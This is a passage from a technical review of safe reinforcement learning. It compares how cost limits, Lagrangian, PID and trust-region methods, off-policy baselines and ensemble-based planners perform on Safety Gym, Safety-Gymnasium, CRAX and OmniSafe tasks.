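Their table supports their claim that the stricter agent did worst on reward, but not that it did worst on safety. It had a lower cost rate on six of the seven tasks. On PointGoal1, this amounts to about 111,000 unsafe steps during training, compared with 180,000 for the less strict agent. The stricter agent's final cost was lower on four tasks and higher on three, though results varied widely between runs (43.7 ± 35.4 on PointButton1). It exceeded its cost limit of 2 on five tasks, and on the other two it met the limit but earned almost no reward.

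In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost followed the limit on all the tasks, and tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lost substantially more return than loosening it from 25 to 35 gained. One would expect this from ideal agents in any CMDP. Let V(d) be the best return possible under limit d. An agent could toss a fair coin before each episode to choose between the best policies for limits of 15 and 35. Its average cost would be at most 25, and its average return would be halfway between V(15) and V(35). V(25) must be at least that high, so going from 25 to 15 loses at least as much return as going from 25 to 35 gains.

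The task therefore makes some loss of return unavoidable at low limits. On PointGoal1, however, that loss must be small, because Latyshev and colleagues' own model-based method, SPOWL, reached a return of 26.9 at a cost of 1.5, while the agent that ignored safety reached 27.5. PPO-Lagrangian's return of 8.5 with a limit of 2 is thus due to how it learns, not to the task.

A looser limit does not always improve performance. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, tests CPO and another constrained method, CUP, at limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CPO performed better at the two looser limits, but CUP's final accuracy was lowest at the loosest one. CUP's result could be partly chance, since each limit had three seeds. Neither method met the strictest limit within 5 million steps.

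### One limit for every task, or one per task

Researchers disagree about whether to adjust the limit to the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues for adjusting it. With a uniform limit of 20 on Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lagrangian earned 23.5 on Goal but only 1.8 on Push and 2.6 on Button. The three other methods also earned close to nothing on Push and Button, so those tasks no longer showed which method was better.

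Wagner and colleagues warn against tuning the cost limit. When they raised it from 0 to 15 for existing model-free methods, the agents became much less safe on easier tasks, such as Velocity and Car Circle, without earning substantially more reward. On harder tasks, the agents earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

A cost limit at which every method fails doesn't show which is best, but an experimenter who picks the limit for each task after seeing results can make almost any method look good. Choosing several limits in advance and reporting results for all of them avoids both problems.

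### Why low limits stop some methods from learning

The Lagrangian update rule helps explain the collapse in returns. After each batch, it changes the penalty weight λ by η·(C − d), where η is the step size, C is the episodic cost and d is the cost limit. Since C cannot be negative, λ cannot fall by more than η·d in one update.

With η = 0.01 and d = 25, an episodic cost of 50 raises λ by 0.25, and a single update at zero cost reverses the increase. With d = 2, the same cost raises λ by 0.48, and reversing that takes 24 updates at zero cost. With d = 0, λ can never fall. When d is low, an agent that has many accidents early in training can therefore face a heavy penalty long after it has begun to have them less often, and may learn to stay still.

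CPO has a similar problem, although it doesn't use this rule. When its policy exceeds the limit, it switches to a recovery phase that optimizes only for lower cost. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between its updates and the direction that would most increase reward. With a limit of 0, the angles were mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the updates did little to improve reward and sometimes reduced it.

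### Discounted and undiscounted budgets

The same cost limit can mean different things in different papers, depending on how they add up costs. Ray and colleagues weight all costs in an episode equally. Many algorithms instead use a discounted sum, which multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Tomilin and colleagues constrain discounted cost but evaluate policies by undiscounted cost.

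Suppose an agent incurs an average cost of 0.025 per step throughout an episode of 1,000 steps:

undiscounted cost = 0.025 × 1,000 = 25

discounted cost = 0.025 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.025 × 100 = 2.5

If a programmer applies the limit of 25 to the discounted sum by mistake, the agent can average a cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 unsafe steps per episode. The opposite mistake, applying 2.5 to the undiscounted sum, makes the limit ten times too strict.

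The conversion assumes that violations are spread evenly. Twenty-five unsafe steps have a discounted cost of about 22 at the start of an episode, but only about 0.001 at the end. An agent that minimises discounted cost from the start of the episode therefore gains little by avoiding late violations. The mismatch disappears when the limit is zero, because the sum of costs, discounted or undiscounted, is zero only if no step is unsafe.

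The cost limit used by Milosevic and colleagues shows how easily discounted and undiscounted budgets get mixed up. Their method treats a violation as a chance that the agent stops earning reward, so it needs a limit per step rather than a total budget. They multiply d by (1 − γ), which gives 0.25 for d = 25 and γ = 0.99. This is correct if 25 is a discounted budget, but ten times too loose if it means 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, or 0.025 per step. Their results tables report undiscounted costs, so the usual limit of 25 per episode applies there. On PointGoal, their two algorithms ended with costs of about 58 and 60 per episode after 1 million steps. That is roughly 0.06 per step, which is well within 0.25, but both costs are more than twice the per-episode limit.

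Planners check predicted costs over a few steps at a time, so the cost limit for an episode has to be scaled to that horizon. Latyshev and colleagues point out that a planner looking three steps ahead with a predicted cost limit of 1 could commit about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. To match a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, its threshold would have to be 0.075.

| Form of the limit | Value equivalent to 25 per 1,000 steps |
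|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps | 25 |
| Average per step | 0.025 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 2.5 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.995 | 5.0 |
| Undiscounted sum over a three-step plan | 0.075 |

### Comparing a method that aims at zero with one allowed 25

Liu and colleagues compared model-free agents, which had a cost limit of 10, with a planner that looks for action sequences with no predicted violations. Under their ranking rule, a Lagrangian agent that settles near its limit, as designed, would rank below any planner with a cost of 5. The comparison of rewards is also unfair to the planner, which must avoid risky shortcuts that the other agents are allowed to take.

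The different cost limits don't explain the whole gap, because model-free agents also did badly when Liu and colleagues and Latyshev and colleagues gave them low limits. But Latyshev and colleagues ran their test for only 5 million steps, half the usual length for Point and Car robots, and a value of η that works for a limit of 25 may work poorly for a limit of 2.

Near-zero limits probably favour planners over Lagrangian methods. A planner rejects unsafe-looking plans directly, so it doesn't rely on a penalty weight, which is slow to come down. But some plans still have to pass this check. Latyshev and colleagues tried fixed thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 in a planner that estimates long-term cost. Early in training the estimates were high because the agent's policy was still unsafe, and returns improved only once the estimates fell below the threshold. At very low thresholds the agent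 explored too little to learn much, and at higher ones violations rose steeply. SPOWL avoids a fixed threshold by comparing each plan with the predicted cost of its current policy.

At cost limits near zero, a model-free method designed for a zero limit, such as Wagner and colleagues' SB-TRPO, is a better baseline for a model-based planner than PPO-Lagrangian. With PPO-Lagrangian as the baseline, differences in results may be due more to the Lagrangian update rule than to the planner's use of a model.

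### A procedure

1. Train an agent that ignores cost for as many steps as the methods under test. If its episodic cost is already below a proposed limit, that limit does not bind.
2. Choose at least three limits before training the methods to be compared. Include 25, so that the results are comparable with earlier work, and a limit near zero, such as 1 or 2. Exactly zero rules out some methods: *SHAPO* (2026) omits Sauté RL, which tracks the unspent part of a cost budget, from its zero-limit tasks for this reason.
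3. Decide which policies have to meet the limit. Ray and colleagues apply it to the finished policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to every policy that the agent uses during training, which is much stricter.
4. Convert each limit into the form that each algorithm uses, and report the discount factor and the episode length.
5. Retrain every method at every limit, with the same number of seeds.
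6. Plot the final return against the episodic cost that each agent actually reached, and make a second plot with total training cost on the horizontal axis.

The plots let readers compare methods at equal cost even if the methods had different targets. The points that no other point beats on both return and cost form the Pareto frontier. If one method's frontier is higher at every cost, that method is better whatever the limit. If the frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much cost is acceptable, and an average over limits would hide that. *SHAPO* uses a similar plot to test a change to PID-Lagrangian, varying the starting value of λ instead of the limit. The modified version had the better frontier at every starting value.

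Testing four limits with five seeds each on the SG6 tasks would take 3 billion environment steps for one model-free algorithm on the 2019 schedule. Using only PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 reduces that to 400 million and still covers one task where a limit of 25 is moderate and one where it is severe.

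## What model-free methods achieve

How good a model-based method looks depends on which model-free method it is compared with. These baselines range from the five on-policy algorithms of 2019, which trained for 10 million steps on the simpler robots, to off-policy methods that now get good results on some of the same tasks in 3 million steps.

### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues ran their five algorithms on all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with three seeds per environment and a cost limit of 25 for the three constrained algorithms. Doggo agents trained for 100 million steps, ten times as long as the others. In the normalised scores below, unconstrained PPO scores 1 on every measure, and a violation of 0 means the final policy met the cost limit.

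| Algorithm | Return, SG18 | Violation, SG18 | Cost rate, SG18 | Return, SG6 | Violation, SG6 | Cost rate, SG6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.38 | 0.056 | 0.323 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.57 | 0.025 | 0.322 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 1.02 | 0.573 | 0.677 |

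SG18 is the full set of environments, and SG6 is a subset that takes less compute. On SG18, the Lagrangian methods took about a quarter as many unsafe steps in training as PPO and roughly met the limit. For example, if PPO's episodic cost is 125, a violation of 0.018 means exceeding the limit by 1.8 unsafe steps per episode. But their returns were at least two thirds lower than PPO's. Most of this loss came from crowded environments. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 51% of PPO's return at level 1 but only 15% at level 2, which is more crowded.

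TRPO-Lagrangian performs better than PPO-Lagrangian. On SG6, it achieved one and a half times the return at the same cost rate. A study that uses only PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline therefore compares its method with the weaker of these two 2019 algorithms.

CPO achieved far higher returns than either, but it exceeded the cost limit in nearly every environment. On the Doggo environments, its excess cost was slightly larger than unconstrained PPO's. These results contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, whose lead author, Achiam, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper. Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors. At each update, CPO uses an approximation of how cost depends on the policy to estimate how far it can change the policy without exceeding the limit. If the estimate is too optimistic, the new policy exceeds the limit, and the next update makes a fresh estimate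 in the same way.

Lagrangian methods also approximate, but their penalty weight λ carries over between updates and rises as long as the measured cost exceeds the limit. This feedback probably explains why their errors did not accumulate. Some of CPO's excess cost may also be due to its implementation. In a comparison by Ji and colleagues, CPO's cost on PointGoal1 was 1.99 times the limit with OpenAI's code and 1.10 times with their own.

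The constrained algorithms failed with the four-legged Doggo robot. PPO learned to walk and navigate with it, but PPO-Lagrangian ended with a normalised return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian with 0.05. A robot that can't walk yet gets little reward, so a rising penalty may train it to stand still before it learns that walking increases its reward. Later results suggest that the difficulty lies in combining walking with a cluttered environment. In Ji and colleagues' experiments on DoggoCircle1, PPO-Lagrangian achieved a return of 32.0, compared with PPO's 41.6, while cutting the episodic cost from 829 to 12. On DoggoGoal2, none of their eight constrained methods achieved a return above 0.3, while PPO reached 42.

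### How the later on-policy methods work

Most later methods change how the algorithm sets the penalty or how it limits each update. PID control replaces the Lagrangian rule for λ. If e is the episodic cost minus the limit, then

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·Δe)

where Σe is the sum of e over all updates so far, Δe is its latest change, and the three K's are constants. The plain Lagrangian rule corresponds to the middle term alone. Under that rule λ is at its highest just as the cost gets back down to the limit, and it then pushes the policy on into excessive caution. The first term avoids this. With K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, the values that Ji and colleagues use, a first measured cost of 60 against a limit of 25 adds 0.35 through the sum and another 3.5 through the first term. The 3.5 disappears as soon as the cost is back at 25.

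FOCOPS addresses nearly the same problem as CPO in two stages. It first computes the best action probabilities without requiring that a neural network be able to represent them, then trains the network to match those probabilities as closely as possible. This avoids CPO's most fragile calculation, inverting a very large matrix.

P3O limits updates the way PPO does and adds a penalty for cost, with a coefficient that grows while the agent violates the cost limit. In the version that Tomilin and colleagues wrote for CRAX, the coefficient starts at 0.01, rises or falls by 10% at a time, and cannot exceed 50. The agent begins with almost no penalty, since the coefficient takes 49 increases in a row to reach 1.

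Sauté RL, which has no multiplier, adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is used up. An agent that has used most of its budget can therefore act more carefully for the rest of the episode, which an ordinary agent cannot do because its observations don't include the cost it has incurred. The even simpler CRPO takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it is not.

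SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues designed for a cost limit of zero, calculates the largest cost reduction that one update could achieve. It requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in their main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. If it required 100%, it would be the same as CPO.

All of these methods are on-policy, so none of them reuses old data.

### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

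Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained on-policy methods with a cost limit of 25. The ones not yet described are RCPO, an early and simple Lagrangian method, and PCPO and CUP, which first improve the reward and then move the policy back towards the safe region. Each cell gives the finished policy's return, then its episodic cost.

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | CarGoal2 |
|---|---|---|---|
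| PPO (ignores cost) | 26.3 / 48.2 | 32.6 / 58.9 | 31.6 / 215.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 / 37.6 | 14.6 / 9.8 | 0.6 / 16.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 / 22.9 | 27.5 / 27.3 | 3.3 / 47.2 |
| PPO with PID control | 8.2 / 26.3 | 1.0 / 61.7 | 0.1 / 23.1 |
| RCPO | 13.9 / 24.7 | 18.5 / 21.5 | 2.6 / 25.5 |
| CPO | 20.5 / 27.4 | 26.2 / 40.7 | 3.6 / 32.6 |
| PCPO | 18.8 / 20.5 | 20.6 / 35.4 | 1.8 / 57.8 |
| CUP | 12.0 / 18.2 | 6.4 / 15.7 | 2.5 / 125.8 |
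| FOCOPS | 14.8 / 33.0 | 17.6 / 23.2 | 3.3 / 23.0 |

The best policy within the cost limit achieved 72% of PPO's return on PointGoal1, 57% on CarGoal1 and 10% on CarGoal2. A different method produced the best policy on each task. TRPO-Lagrangian again had a higher return and lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1.

The Velocity tasks are much easier. On average over six robots, PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and return by 45% relative to PPO. A robot in these tasks has to control its own speed and doesn't face a new layout of obstacles in every episode.

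Ji and colleagues also found that PPO with PID control spent less of its training far above the cost limit than PPO-Lagrangian did. Its cost was steadier, but its final policy was not always good. On CarGoal1, it ended with a return of 1.0 and a cost more than twice the limit.

Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and trained each method for 20 million steps with five seeds. On PointGoal2, three groups emerged:

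- CUP and FOCOPS earned the most, 7.2 and 6.5, with costs of 110 and 88.
- CPO, C-TRPO and PPO with PID control had costs between 9 and 17 but negative returns.
- SB-TRPO earned 2.4 at a cost of 18, and 68% of its episodes had no unsafe steps.

SB-TRPO offers the best compromise here, but its return is only about a tenth of what an agent that ignores cost typically gets on this task, and its training run was twice as long as the 2019 standard. P3O did better on the Velocity task with Swimmer, a snake-like robot, with a return of 110 at a cost of 0.2, compared with SB-TRPO's return of 49 at a cost of 0.9.

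### Speed and violations in CRAX

CRAX has the most thorough recent ranking of on-policy methods. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps with ten seeds each. The top method on each task is the one with the highest return among policies with a cost below 25.

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Share of tasks with cost below 25 |
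|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO (ignores cost) | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID control | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method, but it was among those that earned less reward. The last column exaggerates some of the differences between methods because it counts small and large failures equally. PID control failed on five tasks, but its highest cost was only 26.5. Sauté's failure on the easiest Humanoid Velocity task counts the same as any one of those five, though its cost was 481.

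Tomilin and colleagues also measured learning speed and violations during training for four of the methods, on the easiest level of each task. P3O learned fastest on average, with a reward efficiency of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PID control. It also had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks. On Humanoid Velocity, its average cost over the run was more than twice the limit. These results are consistent with P3O's very small starting penalty, which lets the agent pursue reward freely early in training.

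As its designers intended, PID control overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method overshot. The two methods finished with similar scores on many of these tasks, so a table of final results would not show most of this benefit.

FOCOPS learned fastest on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, where a robot arm reaches for targets, but it barely learned on three of the locomotion tasks. On Humanoid Velocity, it was the only one of the four methods to stay within the limit throughout training, though the robot had hardly learned to move and so was unlikely to go too fast. Its final return there was 228, less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's 2,443.

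These experiments don't test the kind of sample efficiency that matters for model-based methods. A run of 500 million steps is 50 times as long as the 2019 runs with Point and Car. Tomilin and colleagues recorded results every million steps, so an agent that trained for 10,000 steps would have finished long before the first result. Their measure of speed, reward efficiency, is also too coarse, because reaching the final return after 1 million steps instead of 5 million would raise it by less than 0.01. CRAX makes such long runs practical by simulating thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, which is useful for comparing algorithms but impossible with a single physical robot.

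### Off-policy methods

Off-policy methods are the fairest comparison for model-based ones because both learn repeatedly from stored experience. The simplest are SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian. TD3 resembles SAC but learns a single action for each situation instead of a probability distribution over actions. CVPO alternates between calculating improved action probabilities that respect the cost limit and fitting the policy to them. WCSAC modifies SAC to limit the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the average over all outcomes.

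*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds a safeguard to SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian. When the learned cost function predicts that the policy's action is too dangerous, the algorithm tries a few small random changes to that action. It picks one that lowers the predicted cost while staying close to the original, and the next update pulls the policy towards it. The strength of this pull never decreases, so if the policy starts choosing dangerous actions again, the correction resumes at full strength, whereas an ordinary λ may have fallen in the meantime. The robot always carries out the policy's original action, so the safeguard affects learning but does not directly block dangerous actions.

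They trained all these methods except WCSAC, and two on-policy methods, for 3 million steps on three navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds per method. Each table cell gives return, then episodic cost.

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 20.6 / 21.3 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 32.6 / 26.9 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 23.5 / 24.1 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 34.7 / 16.5 |
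| SAC with PID control | 26.2 / 26.5 | 34.8 / 23.1 | 33.2 / 22.0 |
| TD3 with PID control | 23.9 / 23.1 | 30.7 / 25.3 | 35.2 / 20.5 |
| CVPO | 26.8 / 24.9 | 34.3 / 23.5 | 32.4 / 25.1 |
| SAC with SGPC | 25.6 / 12.6 | 31.8 / 13.0 | 29.4 / 14.4 |
| TD3 with SGPC | 23.3 / 9.6 | 29.5 / 14.4 | 33.8 / 8.8 |
| CPO (on-policy) | 7.1 / 19.4 | 12.1 / 29.6 | 12.0 / 31.1 |
| CUP (on-policy) | 9.9 / 18.5 | 17.2 / 11.9 | 6.9 / 24.4 |

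With the same number of steps, every off-policy method earned more reward than either on-policy method on all three tasks, and at least twice as much on PointGoal1. The on-policy agents were still improving on several tasks when training stopped, so the gap reflects slower learning and not necessarily a lower eventual reward. SGPC roughly halved the cost on PointGoal1 compared with the plain Lagrangian versions.

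The robots in these experiments had 90 lidar bins for each kind of object instead of the standard 16. They could therefore locate hazards more precisely, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Ji and colleagues. Reliability is also a problem, since SAC-Lagrangian's return of 20.6 on PointGoal1 has a standard deviation of 10.3, about what one would expect if four of the five runs succeeded and one earned nothing.

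The off-policy advantage was much less consistent on the Velocity tasks, where most runs lasted 1 million steps. With Ant, TD3-Lagrangian earned a return of 2,540 at a cost of 20, but SAC-Lagrangian earned only 1,331, less than the on-policy CPO, which earned 2,369 at a cost of 35. With Hopper, the on-policy CUP had the highest return of any method, 1,386, at a cost of 11. On-policy learning can be fairly quick on such tasks. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian levelled off at a return of nearly 3,000 on Safety-Gymnasium's Ant Velocity task after about 1.9 million steps.

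Off-policy methods can also keep most of their return under strict cost limits. PPO-Lagrangian lost about 40% of its return on PointGoal1 when Latyshev and colleagues tightened the limit from 25 to 2. When Liu, Zhang and Cong tightened the limit from 25 to 5, TD3-Lagrangian's return fell only from 23.5 to 22.7, with a cost of 4.1. The two studies used different strict limits and different sensors, but a large loss of return under strict limits is evidently not a general property of model-free learning, or even of the Lagrangian method. CVPO also kept its return, at 25.8, but its cost of 7.3 exceeded the limit of 5.

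In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues compared SAC-Lagrangian with PPO-Lagrangian on four tasks, again over 500 million steps, and their results are less favorable to off-policy learning. SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit on all four tasks. It earned 4,988 on Humanoid Height, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, and slightly more on Reacher Reach. PPO-Lagrangian earned more on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, partly because SAC-Lagrangian was too conservative, with costs of 5.4 and 0.4 against a limit of 25.

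This comparison is weak evidence about the value of storing past experience, because the replay buffer held only the latest million steps, or 0.2% of the run. With 2,048 robots acting at once, the buffer held fewer than 500 steps from each, about half an episode of Point Goal, so an accident dropped out soon after it happened. The algorithm also used each stored step only 16 times on average. These settings suit a fast simulator, but an off-policy agent that has to learn from scarce data would keep its experience for longer and reuse it more.

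### How the 2019 conjecture has held up

Ray and colleagues expected agents trained with on-policy methods to keep causing harm because they forget their accidents and have to repeat them. Most later experiments can't test this because they allow 25 unsafe steps per episode, and a well-tuned agent is supposed to keep taking about that many, whatever it remembers. PID control reduces violations above this limit but not those within it.

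The zero-limit experiments are more informative, and their results on the navigation tasks fit the conjecture. After 20 million steps of training with SB-TRPO, the agent still took 18 unsafe steps per episode on PointGoal2. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect every method they tested. Each of their updates uses 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes. If 68% of those episodes are free of violations, only six or seven contain violations the agent can learn from.

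On Hopper Velocity, however, CPO reached a cost of zero with a return of 880, slightly higher than SB-TRPO's. An on-policy agent can evidently eliminate violations when the danger is simple and looks the same in every episode.

Replay buffers are much less certain to reduce violations during training than to speed up learning. The scores of the off-policy agents above come from test episodes with finished policies, so they don't include violations during training. Shorter training should reduce total violations, but there is little sign that the average training step also becomes safer. On the hardest level of Eckel and colleagues' Circle2D task, WCSAC had the same cost rate as CPO despite its replay buffer.

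On PointGoal1, a model-based method needs to beat an agent such as CVPO or TD3-Lagrangian, which reaches a return of about 24 to 27 within 3 million steps while staying near the limit. Beating PPO-Lagrangian after 10 million steps would show much less, since a model-free off-policy agent can probably do that too.

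## Results for dynamics ensembles and planning

A dynamics ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same prediction task, so their disagreement shows where the predictions are uncertain. Researchers using these ensembles report competent agents on PointGoal1 and similar tasks after 10,000 to 1 million steps, fewer than the 3 million the off-policy agents had.

### How MPC-RCE chooses an action

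Liu and colleagues proposed a planner called MPC-RCE in 2020. MPC, or model predictive control, means planning several steps ahead, taking only the first step and then planning again. RCE, the robust cross-entropy method, searches for a good plan.

The agent learns two models from stored data. An ensemble of four networks for the Point robot, or five for Car, predicts the next state from the current state and the action. A separate classifier made of 400 small decision trees predicts whether a state is unsafe. Before each real action, the planner goes through these steps:

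1. Draw 500 random sequences of eight actions from a normal distribution.
2. Run every sequence through every network, which gives four or five predicted trajectories per sequence.
3. Calculate the sequence's reward as the average over the networks.
4. Calculate its cost from the worst prediction at each step, so a step counts as unsafe if any network's prediction is unsafe.
5. Discard all sequences with a predicted violation and keep the 12 with the highest reward among the rest. If every sequence has a predicted violation, keep the 12 with the lowest cost.
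6. Fit a new normal distribution to the sequences kept, and repeat from step 1 up to about eight times.
7. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.

In symbols, let X be an action sequence and sᵇₜ₊₁ the state that network b predicts after step t. The two scores are:

reward(X) = Σ γᵗ · average over b of r(sᵇₜ₊₁)

cost(X) = Σ βᵗ · maximum over b of c(sᵇₜ₊₁)

The discount factors are γ = 0.98 and β = 0.4. Suppose three networks predict that a sequence will take the robot safely past a hazard, and the fourth predicts that the robot will clip its edge on the third step (t = 2). The sequence's cost is 0.4² = 0.16. Because this is above zero, the planner discards the sequence, however high its reward.

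The planner makes 128,000 predictions for each real action (four networks × 500 sequences × eight steps × eight rounds), whereas a trained policy needs one pass through one network.

### Violations in the first 10,000 steps

Liu and colleagues compared MPC-RCE with two other planners, MPC-CEM and MPC-random, that use the same ensemble and classifier. Both subtract a large penalty from the reward of unsafe sequences instead of discarding them. MPC-CEM refines its sequences over several rounds, as MPC-RCE does, while MPC-random draws 5,000 sequences once and picks the best. The table shows the number of unsafe steps in the first 10,000 steps of training, averaged over three seeds.

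| Task | MPC-RCE | MPC-CEM | MPC-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| PointGoal2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| CarGoal1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| CarGoal2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

MPC-RCE had the fewest violations on every task, by a factor of 10 to 20 at level 1 and 3 to 6 at level 2, where there are more obstacles. The published table does not include the spread between seeds.

These results provide little evidence about the value of pessimism, because Liu and colleagues gave all three planners the same method of sampling trajectories from the ensemble. The planners differ in how they handle a predicted violation. A large enough penalty should have nearly the same effect as discarding unsafe sequences, since it ranks every unsafe sequence below every safe one. But when fewer than 12 sequences are safe, MPC-RCE fits its new distribution to the safe ones alone, while MPC-CEM adds unsafe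 ones to reach 12. This difference should matter most in crowded environments, yet MPC-RCE's advantage was smaller there, so the penalty may have been too small to rule out some high-reward unsafe shortcuts. MPC-RCE also discounts future costs by a factor of 0.4 per step, while MPC-CEM uses 0.98.

Each planner collects its own data during training, so the planners may end up with models of different quality. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) controls for this by testing all three planners on PointGoal1 with the same trained models and random seed. MPC-RCE again had the lowest cost. In one difficult layout, the other two planners' costs jumped, while MPC-RCE gave up some reward and had no violations. This is good evidence that the search procedure matters, though it comes from one task and one seed.

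The table leaves out model-free methods because, according to Liu and colleagues, they commit several orders of magnitude more violations. This can only be true of complete training runs. An agent can't take more than 10,000 unsafe steps in its first 10,000, and even that would be only 43 times MPC-RCE's count on PointGoal2. A more realistic estimate comes from the agent that Latyshev and colleagues trained to ignore safety, which had an episodic cost of 52 on PointGoal1. At that rate it would take 520 unsafe steps in ten episodes, 32 times as many as MPC-RCE but only about three times as many as the other two planners. The model-free baselines update their policies every 30,000 steps, so they would not have learned anything after 10,000.

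### The efficiency claim and the random steps

Liu and colleagues understate the sample efficiency of their method by a factor of ten because of an arithmetic error. One version of their paper compares 5,000 steps for the model-based agents on PointGoal1 with 4 million for TRPO and calls this 80 times more efficient, but the ratio is 800. Another version adds the 5,000 random steps that the agents take before they start planning, for a total of 10,000, and gives the advantage as 40 times instead of 400.

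However, the comparison favours MPC-RCE. TRPO is on-policy and ignores cost, so its 4 million steps are not a measure of how long a safe model-free agent needs. Liu, Zhang and Cong trained their off-policy agents for 3 million steps, which would make the ratio 300, or less if those agents converged sooner.

It is unclear whether the violation table includes violations from the 5,000 random steps. The paper lists the initial data as an input to the algorithm, separate from the training loop. *Constrained Model-based RL with Robust Cross Entropy Method*, which the lead author published as liuzuxin, documents the script behind the table. The script averages the cost of each logged episode over the runs and sums the first N averages, but the documentation doesn't specify whether the log contains the random episodes.

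If the table counts violations from the 5,000 random steps, those steps caused at most seven on CarGoal1, because MPC-RCE's total there is seven. That seems low unless the robot barely left its safe starting position, so the table probably leaves them out. Counting them could change the result considerably. If a random robot had violations as often as the agent that ignores safety, at 52 per 1,000 steps, the random steps would add 260 violations to each planner's total on PointGoal1. MPC-RCE would have 276 and MPC-CEM 444, so MPC-CEM's total would be 1.6 times as high instead of 11 times. A random robot probably covers less ground and has fewer violations than that, but even 50 extra would raise MPC-RCE's total from 16 to 66.

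### Planners after a million steps

OmniSafe's developers reran MPC-RCE and several other ensemble planners for much longer. Their *Model-based Algorithms* gives results after 1 million steps with a cost limit of 1, and the accompanying script uses five seeds. Each cell gives the return, then the episodic cost.

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 |
|---|---|---|
| PETS (ignores cost) | 27.7 / 49.2 | 33.1 / 61.2 |
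| LOOP (ignores cost) | 25.1 / 55.2 | 25.4 / 62.6 |
| CCEPETS | 25.0 / 1.9 | 27.6 / 1.0 |
| RCEPETS | 25.4 / 2.5 | 29.1 / 1.0 |
| CAPPETS | 9.5 / 0.6 | 23.3 / 0.5 |
| SafeLOOP | 22.9 / 0.04 | 22.1 / 0.2 |

PETS is a basic ensemble planner without constraints, and RCEPETS is OmniSafe's version of MPC-RCE. RCEPETS kept 92% of PETS's return on PointGoal1 and 88% on CarGoal1 while cutting the cost by at least 95%. TD3-Lagrangian reached a return of 22.7 on PointGoal1 after 3 million steps, with a cost of 4.1 against a limit of 5. RCEPETS had a higher return and a lower cost with a third of the data, but the two agents had different sensors. OmniSafe's table lists only end-of-training results, not violations during training.

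The comparison between RCEPETS and CCEPETS comes closer to testing pessimism. CCEPETS adapts the earlier constrained cross-entropy method, which Liu and colleagues describe as using the expected cost where their own method uses the worst case. The two rules can produce different results when the cost limit is above zero, as in these experiments, or when no sequence is safe. If the planner accepts only sequences with a cost of exactly zero, both rules accept the same ones, because the worst and average predictions are each zero only when every network predicts zero.

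RCEPETS was no safer than CCEPETS. Its cost was slightly higher on PointGoal1 and the same on CarGoal1. But after 1 million steps the networks have been trained on plenty of data, so their predictions probably seldom differ in ordinary situations. Pessimism should help most in the first few thousand steps, which these results don't cover.

CAPPETS adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost and adjusts its size during training. It had a low cost on both tasks, but its return on PointGoal1 was 9.5 with a standard deviation of 8.6, so some runs probably learned very little. Too much caution could explain this, since an agent that avoids situations where its predictions are uncertain doesn't gather the data needed to improve them.

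SafeLOOP, by Sikchi, Zhou and Held, addresses another weakness of planners. An eight-step plan leaves out anything that happens later, such as reaching a goal or a dead end nine steps away. LOOP adds a learned value function to the end of each plan to estimate the reward still to come, and SafeLOOP adds constraints. SafeLOOP had almost no violations on PointGoal1 or CarGoal1. Its return on CarGoal1 was well below that of PETS, but most of that gap was already present in LOOP, which ignores cost. SafeLOOP's return was only 9% lower than LOOP's on PointGoal1 and 13% lower on CarGoal1.

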